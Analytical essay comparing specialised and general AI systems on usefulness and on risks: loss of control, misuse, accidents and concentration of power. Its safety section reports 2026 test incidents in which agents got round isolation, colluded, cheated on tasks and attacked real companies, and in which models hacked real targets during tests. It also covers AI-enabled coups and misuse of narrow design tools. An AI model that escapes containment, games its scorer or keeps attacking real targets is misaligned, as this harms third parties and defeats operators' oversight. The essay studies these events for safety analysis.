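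General models also seem to outperform commercial products built for doctors. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath and colleagues (2025) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The general models did better on a set of 1,000 items, and GPT-5 did best. Both clinical products probably run on language models themselves. Their specialisation is in the sources they draw on and how they are used, which may still matter to a doctor who wants a reliable citation more than a high exam score.

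In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists read half of the mammograms with help from a program built to read mammograms. It sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. With the program, radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading. The final results, published in January 2026, also showed 12% fewer cancers appearing between screenings, though the trial was designed only to show that the number was no higher than without the program.

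General models were much weaker at reading images when researchers tested them in 2025. On Radiology's Last Exam, a set of 50 difficult cases, GPT-5 made the correct diagnosis 30% of the time and specialist radiologists 83%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 51% two months later, which suggests that the gap is closing quickly. The test covered rare conditions rather than routine mammograms, so it doesn't measure how well a general model would do at screening. Even if the gap closes, a general model would need its own large trial before anyone could claim it has the mammogram program's benefits.

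The pattern was similar in finance. BloombergGPT, a model Bloomberg trained partly on financial text, scored about 43% on ConvFinQA, a set of questions that require arithmetic on company reports. GPT-4 scored about 76%. GPT-4 was newer and probably much larger, so the result shows mainly that size and general reasoning could matter more than training on financial text. Small models trained only to pick out the names of people and companies in documents still beat GPT-4 at that task.

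Purpose-built systems do better where the data are not text. In 2025 the payments company Stripe trained a model on tens of billions of transactions. According to Stripe, the model detected 97% of attempts by criminals to test stolen card numbers on large merchants, up from 59% with its older specialised software. The comparison did not include a chatbot, but a chatbot has not been trained on those transactions and would be a slow and expensive way to screen each one.

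### Proteins, genomes and weather

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 made the most accurate predictions at CASP, a blind test held every two years in which entrants predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its typical error along a protein's backbone was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, and the next best entrant's was almost three. Both its data and its architecture were specialised. It was trained on measured proteins, and its network compared each protein with related ones from other species, because parts of a protein that evolve together are often close together in its folded shape.

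Specialised models have since extended that lead. AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Boltz-2, which MIT and the company Recursion released freely in 2025, also estimates how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs claimed that its private successor to AlphaFold 3 was more than twice as accurate on unfamiliar cases. Outsiders can't check that claim, but the competition is still among purpose-built systems.

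The same holds for genomes. AlphaGenome, another DeepMind model, reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how a mutation will affect the activity of genes. In its 2025 preprint, DeepMind reported that it matched or beat the best earlier models, which were also specialised, on 24 of 26 tests of such effects. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter of DNA from 9.3 trillion letters, much as a chatbot learns from text. Its training method is general, but the model works only on DNA.

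In weather forecasting, specialised AI competes with an established method that simulates the atmosphere from the laws of physics. In 2023, DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on 39 years of weather records, beat the leading European physics model on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The European forecasting centre began running its own AI model alongside its physics model in February 2025. In that year's Atlantic hurricane season, a DeepMind model gave the best storm-track forecasts among the models the US National Hurricane Center compared.

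Breadth within the field helps here too. Microsoft trained its Aurora model on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data, then adapted it to air pollution, ocean waves and cyclones, and it outperformed existing systems at each. Aurora is general for a weather model, but it is still a specialised tool.

### What made AlphaFold possible

Hassabis looks for three things in a problem before applying this approach: a space of possible answers too large to search, enough data or a simulator to learn its structure, and a clear objective. Protein folding had all three. An average protein could take about 10^300 shapes. The public archive held about 150,000 measured structures, which Hassabis calls "just about enough data", and anyone could score a prediction by comparing it with a measured structure.

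The measured protein structures used to train AlphaFold would have cost $15 billion to produce at $100,000 each, which is a low estimate. No company would have paid that to train one model, so AlphaFold depended on public science, although its speed makes this easy to overlook.

The dataset may have exceeded what AlphaFold 2 needed by more than Hassabis implies. Researchers who rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as a public program, OpenFold, retrained it on smaller samples. With about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number, it was nearly as accurate. The program could still draw on the enormous public databases of protein sequences, so this shows only that it could manage with fewer measured shapes.

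Few fields offer the same conditions. Weather forecasting does, because agencies have archived observations for decades and can check each forecast against the weather that follows. Hassabis's next ambition, a simulated cell, is much harder. He expects to move from pairs of molecules to chains of reactions and then to a yeast cell. Nobody has measured the inside of a cell in nearly as much detail as the protein archive contains, and there is no single score for a good simulation. Governments could pay for such measurements, which would help specialised AI more than another model would.

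### Drugs in late trials

Knowing a protein's shape removes one early obstacle in drug discovery. In 2023 Insilico Medicine used an AlphaFold prediction to look for a molecule that would block a protein linked to liver cancer. It found one within 30 days and made only seven compounds in the process. The molecule bound weakly and was only a starting point for developing a drug. Most drug candidates fail much later, because they are toxic or don't help patients.

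Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted 75 molecules that AI-focused companies had brought into trials by the end of 2023. Of those with results, 21 of 24 passed phase 1, which tests mainly for safety, and four of ten passed phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work. The phase 1 rate was well above the industry average. The phase 2 rate was about average, although ten drugs are far too few to be sure.

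Insilico's own lung-disease drug, rentosertib, has since shown encouraging results in a phase 2 trial. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20. But the trial had only 71 patients, split across four groups.

The best candidate for a late-stage success among AI drugs is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. Takeda announced in December 2025 that the pill had succeeded in phase 3, the large trials that precede approval. Its discoverers used software from Schrödinger that relies mainly on physics calculations, so it only loosely counts as an AI drug. As of early 2026, no drug that clearly began with an AlphaFold prediction was publicly known to have reached phase 3. AlphaFold has transformed the study of proteins, but Hassabis's "maybe cured cancer" is still a hope. Drugs developed with general models must pass the same trials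 and have no better record.

### General agents with specialised instruments

General and specialised AI systems increasingly work together. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub described a "virtual lab" in which copies of GPT-4o played a lead scientist and a team of specialists. The agents chose a method for designing nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, against new variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. They carried it out using a protein language model, AlphaFold and Rosetta, an older modelling program. Human scientists produced 92 of the designed proteins in the lab, and two bound better to recent variants.

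GPT-4o could not have predicted the shapes itself. It did the planning, which AlphaFold could not have done but a human team could have, so it saved expert time without adding an ability that people lacked. Companies now sell this combination of a general model and specialised tools. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) describes a version of Claude that connects to laboratory notebooks, gene-analysis software and databases of papers. Anthropic reported that this version scored 0.83 on a test of understanding laboratory protocols, compared with 0.79 for people.

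Anthropic made a bolder claim on 23 September 2026, that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists had asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched a huge collection of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. They picked out 3,500 enzymes, then narrowed those to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Similar repeats occur in CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for gene editing.

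Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years but had not yet published. They had used Claude for much of that time and shared key findings with it. He worries that those conversations helped train later models. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replies that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts, that its biologists cannot see them, and that it knows of no earlier publication on the system.

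No public evidence shows that Mestre's work reached the agents. If Anthropic is right, Claude found the pattern independently but wasn't the first. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that Anthropic credits earlier research with identifying the enzyme and claims credit only for linking it to the repeats. Nobody has yet shown what the system does or that it can edit genes, and the work has not passed peer review.

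Still, the search shows what a general agent might add. A program built to find known kinds of repeat would have been faster and cheaper, but someone would first have had to decide what to look for, whereas Claude started from a vague request. The Copenhagen team's experience is evidence that human specialists can make such a discovery too, though it took them much longer than a day.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

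So far, developers have chosen specialisation for practical reasons. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by LeCun, makes a more ambitious case. It argues that specialisation is the best route to very capable AI and should replace AGI as the field's goal.

They first argue that human intelligence is not general. Evolution shaped human minds for a narrow range of tasks, such as moving about and dealing with one another, and people don't notice the tasks they can't do. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, loses to ordinary chess software. A machine that matched human abilities would therefore not be general, and it would be less useful than it could be.

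Their case for specialists rests on limited resources. Under the "No Free Lunch" theorem, no learning method is best for every possible problem. An AI that spreads a fixed amount of computing over more tasks has less for each. Training on some tasks can also worsen performance on others, as happened with Google's 103 languages, an effect called *negative transfer*. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, and they conclude that the same AI shouldn't also fold laundry.

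Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) is a proposed goal for AI development. An SAI system could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. Its proponents would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They expect it to consist of varied models that learn from unlabelled data and simulate the world, and they doubt that language models alone will achieve it.

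The No Free Lunch theorem gives this argument less support than it seems to, because it covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern, whereas real problems have a lot in common. As an invented example, suppose each of 100 jobs needs ten units of capacity, six of which are the same for every job. A hundred separate specialists need 1,000 units, while one general system needs the shared six plus four for each job, or 406. But a customer who wants only one job done needs just one ten-unit specialist, which is far smaller than the general system. Which design needs less capacity therefore depends on how much the jobs share and how many of them people want done. Medical exams and legal research evidently share a lot, while work on proteins and doing laundry share little.

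Goldfeder and colleagues weaken their case further by accepting that a general system could match a specialist if it developed specialised parts inside. Many large language models already send each piece of text through only some of their parts. Specialisation of this kind is compatible with one company selling one system that does everything. Goldfeder and colleagues also say they accept Sutton's bitter lesson, because a protein model can need less and less human knowledge of proteins and still benefit from training only on proteins. The distinction is fair, but BloombergGPT and the medical models show that concentrating on a subject doesn't always help.

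The case against language models has become much weaker. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that small errors compound as the output gets longer, the same arithmetic that Aguirre applied to 20-step tasks. If one word in a thousand were fatally wrong, a 50,000-word proof would have essentially no chance of being correct. But this calculation does not account for agents' ability to find mistakes, discard failed attempts and check the result with Lean.

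SAI also has some of the faults that its proponents find in AGI. They reject other definitions as impossible to assess, but don't specify which tasks count as useful. Learning speed means little without a list of tasks and an account of what the system already knows, since a system that knows chemistry will learn pharmacology faster than one that doesn't.

Hassabis is closer to this view than his public quarrel with LeCun suggests. He told LeCun online that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with the ability to solve every computable problem. But in his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise somewhat and that none can be best at everything. He values the brain's ability to learn almost anything, which is close to what SAI is meant to do.

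That similarity matters more than the label when choosing between specialised tools and general AI. A system that could quickly learn to outdo people at any job would not be specialised in the way AlphaFold is, and might well exceed most definitions of AGI. The paper argues reasonably for funding varied designs and building strong specialist systems, but it offers little support for avoiding very capable general systems.

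### Which benefits need generality

Hassabis's three conditions are a good guide to what specialised tools could have delivered alone. Protein structures, weather forecasts, mammogram screening and fraud detection fit them well. In each case, the system was built from data that chatbots lack, and its performance can be checked against an outside measurement. Nearly all of these benefits would have come without ChatGPT. There might have been more of them if some of the money and talent that went into chatbots had gone into collecting data.

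A world with only specialised AI tools would have lost the most in work done in ordinary language. People who describe symptoms in their own words, or ask for help with a contract and then a spreadsheet, need a system that can handle whatever they bring up. Developers tried to build such systems from medical or financial text, but general models outperformed them. This kind of help requires a broad system but not necessarily an autonomous one, since a chatbot that only responds to questions can provide most of it.

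Both specialised and general systems have delivered results in mathematics. Proofs have a clear test of success, so specialised systems were competitive up to olympiad level, and they might have gone further with more investment. A general model has produced most of the claimed solutions to open problems in 2026. If even half of them hold up, doing without that model would have been a significant loss for mathematics, though so far a smaller one for everyone else.

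In laboratory science, the strongest case for general AI is for deciding what to try and which instrument to use. Human scientists already do this, so a general agent mostly adds speed, and the value of that speed depends on whether planning was the bottleneck. Planning may have been the bottleneck in a search through DNA databases, but not for a cancer drug waiting on a three-year trial.

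## Whether specialised tools are safer

General systems now do most language tasks better than specialised ones, so the case for building only specialised tools rests mainly on safety. An AI system could escape its operators' control, help someone do deliberate harm, fail by accident, or give too much power to whoever owns it. Specialised tools compare well on loss of control and fairly well on accidents, but badly on misuse.

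### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It meant to keep each agent off the internet and out of contact with the others, but the agents got round both restrictions, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and traces it partly to agents that would not give up on impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

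OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how an automated scorer would mark their work. Many had already obtained the right answer by cheating and expected the scorer to check how they had got it. The scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. The three investigators looked mostly at a single week and did not verify OpenAI's account.

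Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into three organisations during six of them. The models had not needed to escape, because a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. One model recognised that its target was real and carried on. Another published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems, after deciding that the date, 2026, meant its surroundings were staged. The newest of the three stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims.

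Meta and Google had similar cases. A configuration error let a Meta model hack another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google's model entered three companies' systems in May and stopped each time it identified them as real. The same contractor, Irregular, was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google tests, so the three disclosures are weaker evidence of a general pattern than three unrelated accidents would be.

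Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls such events "significant loss of control" in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A United Nations scientific panel uses the term for a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for days, though it could still shut them down once it noticed. This is the same kind of failure as the permanent loss of control that Aguirre fears, but on a much smaller scale.

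### Which properties the incidents needed

Aguirre's three properties did not matter equally in these cases. The ratings below are judgments based on what the companies have disclosed.

| Incident | Autonomy | Intelligence | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Essential: they worked for days without approval | High: they found flaws that nobody had reported | Important: they studied how the test was marked, divided up work and recruited one another |
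| Claude and three organisations | Essential | Modest: well-known methods were enough | Varied: one model tried to get a phone number so that it could open an account |
| Gemini and three companies | Essential | Modest | Slight: it searched for a company's name online |
| Meta's model and one company | Essential | Too little is public | Too little is public |

Autonomy was essential every time. If a person had approved each step, they would have had a chance to notice that the target was a real company. Four researchers at Hugging Face itself had warned about this the year before the attack, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes five levels of autonomy, from a model whose output a program only displays to one that writes and runs new code. A mistake at the lowest level produces a wrong sentence, but at higher levels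 it can make the system choose the wrong tool, and later steps then build on the error. The researchers conclude that risk rises with each level and that the highest should not be developed. Their evidence is a review of products and earlier research, which supports the claim that risk rises but doesn't show by how much.

Generality mattered most in the Hugging Face case. A program that could only search for security flaws might have carried out parts of the break-in, but it would be very unlikely to work out that another company's servers held clues about an exam. Generality mattered much less in the Anthropic and Google cases, where a specialised hacking agent with the same open connection might have done similar damage.

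Something like that may have happened in October 2026. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) describes how ARTEX, an AI tool that looks for security flaws, left a researcher's test and took customer data from the technology company WorkOS. WorkOS discovered the intrusion five days after it began, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system. The researcher came forward and said that it was an accident and that he had deleted the data. WorkOS and an outside firm confirmed that his tool was responsible, but nobody has publicly explained how it got out of the test.

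ARTEX has a narrow job, but Origo does not report whether it runs on a general language model. If it does, ARTEX is a general system labelled as specialised, and its case belongs with the other incidents. Otherwise, it is the closest known case of a narrow AI agent doing what the general ones did.

Software can get out of control without being general or intelligent. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a small program that copied itself between computers much faster than he had intended, and it disabled perhaps a tenth of the early internet. But it could only follow the instructions Morris had written, so administrators who understood the program could stop it within days. An agent that can look for another route when blocked is harder to stop.

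No tool like AlphaFold is known to have escaped control, and it is hard to see how one could, since it returns a prediction and stops. The record is less informative about specialised agents, because the companies ran their general models with reduced safeguards and instructed them to break into things, and nobody does this with driverless cars. A fair comparison would give a narrow hacking agent and a general one the same test and the same accidental access to the internet, but no company has published one.

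### Misuse of narrow tools

A narrow scope protects people from misuse only if the subject is harmless, so it gives little protection in chemistry. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, reported an experiment with software that proposed new medicines and normally avoided toxic ones. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, they had it seek toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including known nerve agents and new compounds.

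The researchers made none of these molecules. Some of the predictions were probably wrong, and an attacker would still need controlled ingredients, a laboratory and considerable skill. The demonstration therefore shows that a narrow tool can supply dangerous ideas, not that it can supply weapons. It also required no autonomy or general knowledge, so a ban on general agents would not have prevented it.

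Biological design tools, which propose proteins or genetic sequences, have caused a similar debate. Jonas Sandbrink, then a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, argued in 2023 that chatbots might help more people cause the harm that experts already can, while design tools might help experts cause greater harm. On this view, specialised AI could make the worst possible attack more harmful even if it didn't make attacks more common.

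Sceptics reply that biologists still have to make and test whatever a program proposes, and most designs fail. This work slows attackers as well as drug companies, though attackers may settle for a cruder result. Defenders can also respond. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that protein design tools could disguise dangerous proteins from the software that gene-synthesis companies use to screen orders. They told the companies before publishing, and updated software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

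Developers have done less to prevent misuse of specialised tools than of chatbots. Epoch AI found in early 2025 that only 3% of 375 biological AI models had any safeguards. Most chatbots refuse at least some dangerous requests. The makers of Evo 2, the genome model, left viruses that infect people and other complex organisms out of its training data. But users can train an open-weight model further, so its makers cannot be sure that such a gap will last.

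The best evidence on general models comes from a 2026 randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. About half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed the core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

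This is only slightly reassuring, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where its success rate was 69% compared with 55% for the other group. None of these differences was statistically significant. After pooling the results, the researchers estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have made success less likely or more than twice as likely.

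The models also dated from mid-2025, and nobody has published a similar trial with the much stronger models of 2026. The trial didn't test whether the models help trained biologists, who are more likely to use design tools. Neither the 2022 demonstration nor the novice trial tested the two kinds of system together, which may be the most dangerous case, since a general assistant could explain a specialised program to someone who couldn't otherwise use it.

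Bengio and colleagues accept that although their proposed Scientist AI would have no goals, someone could still use it to design a bioweapon or write propaganda suited to particular voters. They would apply its harm check to its own answers too, but they say technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties. A narrow tool has one advantage here, because a program for designing proteins cannot also write propaganda. Regulators could concentrate on the few specialised subjects that are dangerous, as Aguirre proposes with his exception for expert virology systems.

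### Accidents and assurance

The strongest practical argument for narrow tools is that people can measure how often they fail. Relins and Birks (2026) develop this argument for policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, which had not yet passed peer review. Before building a narrow tool, developers have to define its task and collect examples with correct answers. Those examples let them calculate an error rate and compare it between ethnic groups. They can also vary one input at a time to see what drives a result.

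The arithmetic of testing depends on a bounded task. Suppose a program that compares photographs makes no mistakes on 3,000 pairs drawn at random from real police work. If its true error rate were one in a thousand, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.999^3000 ≈ 5%

The police can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that, as long as the photographs stay similar. They cannot be as confident about a chatbot that officers might ask to summarise a statement one day and assess a threat the next, because there is no fixed set of tasks to sample from, and two experts may disagree about whether a summary is fair.

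Human review is also easier with a narrow tool. An officer can weigh a possible face match against other facts, such as where the suspect was that day. But checking a summary of 400 pages for a missing detail means reading all 400 pages. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force cannot check the output meaningfully and still save the full amount of time.

They recommend that public bodies use a narrow tool wherever one can solve the problem and the data, methods and expertise to build it exist. Where a narrow tool won't do, the agency should record why. They would also pause the use of general AI in police operations until researchers can measure how it behaves there. A program that performs a single police task but runs on a general language model counts as general, because the rule applies to the underlying model.

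The preference rule is sensible, but Relins and Birks overstate how hard general models are to measure. A police force could limit one to a single question, such as whether a report mentions a knife, and test it on thousands of labelled reports. The resulting error rate would be as valid as a specialised model's, though the force would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model. The rule also needs a comparison of results. General models have beaten specialised ones on many medical questions, so a hospital that chose the narrower system only because it was narrower could make more mistakes.

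The poor record of narrow systems shows that people don't always measure faults that they could measure. Epic's sepsis program is one example. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined another, software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the software underrated their needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients selected from 18% to 47%. The researchers could prove the fault because the software gave every patient a score, but hospitals had already used it on a very large number of people.

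Self-driving cars provide evidence for both sides. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The software's narrowness contributed to her death, since it did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, which is common. But because crashes and miles driven can be counted, Waymo could compare its driverless cars with human drivers. Its researchers estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury over 56.7 million miles to January 2025.

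No comparable figure exists for general agents, whose work ranges from booking flights to rewriting company databases. They may or may not have accidents more often than driverless cars, but driverless cars have the advantage that a regulator can measure their accident rate.

### Concentration of power

Specialised tools, even programs that only match faces, can already strengthen a government against its own people. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protests.

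A narrow AI tool could replace only some of the people a government relies on. Facial recognition, for example, still requires police to make the arrests. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that general AI could remove this dependence on people. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group might seize power without persuading many people to help.

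This is a good reason to expect the greatest danger from capable general agents, but so far it is only an argument, and the evidence from China concerns specialised AI. Limiting AI to narrow tools would leave the form of control already used in China in place. It would prevent the larger form of control only if governments applied the limit to their own armies and security services.

### Many tools joined together

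Combining specialised tools could undo much of the case for them. If a company connects a program that plans, one that writes code and one that sends messages, the result may behave like a single general agent even though no part is general.

Whether a combination of specialised tools acts like a general system depends mostly on what decides the next step. Suppose a laboratory sends every protein through a shape predictor, then a molecule designer, then a toxicity test. The order is fixed, so the combination can do only what its designers arranged. Now suppose a language model chooses which program to run and what to do with the answer, as GPT-4o did in the virtual lab that designed nanobodies. This system can pursue aims nobody planned for, and its narrow tools limit it only a little. Relins and Birks would classify any chain with one general step as general. That may be too strict when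 the general step only copies dates from a form, but it is clearly right when that step makes the plan.

The objection is therefore strong against tools under a general coordinator and much weaker against tools run in a fixed sequence. Between these is a case where many narrow agents act on their own and affect one another. Bengio and colleagues think a narrow agent might be safe to operate if its limited abilities make loss of control unlikely enough, especially if its actions are limited too. They see a risk that such agents could collude, as with Drexler's services. This can happen without anyone programming it, simply because each agent pursues its own objective well.

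They make that argument mainly about superintelligent systems, which could recognise a shared interest and plan around it. There is some evidence that it also applies to much simpler ones. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let basic pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, yet they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while and then gradually raised it again. A later study of German petrol stations found that in places with two stations, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted pricing software.

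Narrow programs can also do harm together without any collusion. On 6 May 2010, an automated program began selling a very large number of share-index contracts, and high-speed trading programs reacted to it and to one another. In one 14-second period, those programs traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, because they were mostly passing the same ones back and forth. Share prices across the United States collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. A five-second halt in trading stopped the fall in the contracts, and the programs had no means of getting round the halt and were not designed to look for one.

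OpenAI's agents did have such means. The company had separated them, but after it wiped their first message board, they built another. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. By pooling their work, they achieved things that Wijk and colleagues doubt even a very long-lived agent could have managed alone. This is the best evidence that joining systems together can create new dangers, though it concerns general agents, most of them copies of two models. It is a bad sign for any design that relies on keeping agents apart. Drexler also relied on making agents different from one another, which the incident did not test.

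A company that wants the safety of narrow tools has to limit the connections between them as well as the tools themselves. It could fix the order in which the tools run, log every message between them and keep a person in charge of the plan. With those limits, the company would lose some of the speed that makes general agents attractive.

The table compares the dangers by type of system. "Missing" means that no good public evidence exists either way.

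| System | Loss of control | Misuse | Accident | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised tool that only gives answers | No known case | Serious for some chemistry and biology tools, slight for most others; real help to attackers: missing | Measurable, but hospitals have used faulty tools widely | Documented for facial recognition |
| Specialised agent, such as a driverless car | One possible case, WorkOS; fair comparison with general agents: missing | Depends on the field; comparative evidence: missing | Deaths on record; rates measurable for driving | Missing |
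| General chatbot | No known break-in without added tools | Many subjects; no significant help to novices in one trial of 2025 models | Measurable only for fixed questions | Missing |
| General agent | Several cases in 2026, mostly during tests | Probably the widest range; laboratory trial with 2026 models: missing | Overall rate: missing | Potentially the greatest, but only by argument |
| Specialised tools in a fixed sequence | No known case | Missing | Errors can pass from one tool to the next; overall rate: missing | Missing |
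| Many specialised agents affecting one another | No known escape; pricing programs have learned to collude | Missing | Documented in financial markets | Missing |

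## Whether the pace can still be changed

To prevent or delay the most dangerous general agents, companies and governments would have to give up something they want. People have done this with other technologies, though rarely with one expected to bring as much money or power as AI.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace lists technologies that people held back even though somebody stood to gain from them, including human cloning, nuclear power, fracking and geoengineering. Medicine has many cases too. US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, although strep A kills about 500,000 people a year. AI Impacts, the research group Grace co-founded, has since studied such cases as "resisted technological temptations".

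Few of these cases needed a treaty, let alone a world government. Most of the restraint came from ordinary regulators, ethics committees and public distaste. The list is good evidence that people sometimes resist a useful technology, but it can't show how often, because Grace was looking for cases of restraint. She also allows that some of the technologies, such as biological weapons, may not have been very useful.

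### Two successes and a failure

Human germline editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed the policies of 96 countries and found that 75 prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed such pregnancies. Many laboratories could attempt the procedure, but few parents need it, since those who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead. The restraint may not last if demand grows. In 2025 American start-ups raised money for research towards embryo editing.

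Restricting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in fridges and spray cans, cost industry more. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation for years. It supported international limits in 1986, when it expected US rules anyway and could hope to sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments turned this into a phase-out. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Air measurements can also reveal cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

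The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspectors, and Soviet officials could pass off the laboratories as civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Other governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but some Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too.

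| Case | What restraint cost | Whether others could detect cheating | Who had to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germline editing | Little, because embryo screening usually works | Partly: births are hard to hide for ever, and colleagues talk | Many laboratories, most of them already opposed |
| CFCs | A cheap product, with substitutes on the way | Yes, from air samples | A few large producers, then nearly every country |
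| Soviet bioweapons | A weapon that rivals might secretly have | Barely | Above all, two superpowers |

Incentives and detection seem to have mattered more than the number of parties in these three cases, as the one that failed involved the fewest. This is some evidence against the common claim that AI will be hard to slow because too many companies and countries are involved.

The incentives to restrict AI are weaker than they were for CFCs. Specialised tools can replace general agents in some jobs, but nobody is close to selling a harmless substitute for general agents in every job. Cheating on an AI agreement would be harder to detect than CFC production but easier to detect than a germ laboratory. DuPont's change of mind is the most encouraging part of the history, because it shows that a company that won't stop alone may still support a rule that also binds its competitors.

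### Chips as a point of control

Governments that want to limit AI usually start with compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, whereas nobody can take back a published idea. Officials can count chips and the operations they perform. The supply chain runs through a handful of companies, as Aguirre's plan for compute caps also assumes.

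The United States has tested this kind of control since October 2022 by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. For comparison, Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus data centre that year with 100,000 chips. Export controls evidently made chips harder to get, but with that many still getting through, they would not stop a determined government from training a large model. China is also developing its own chips.

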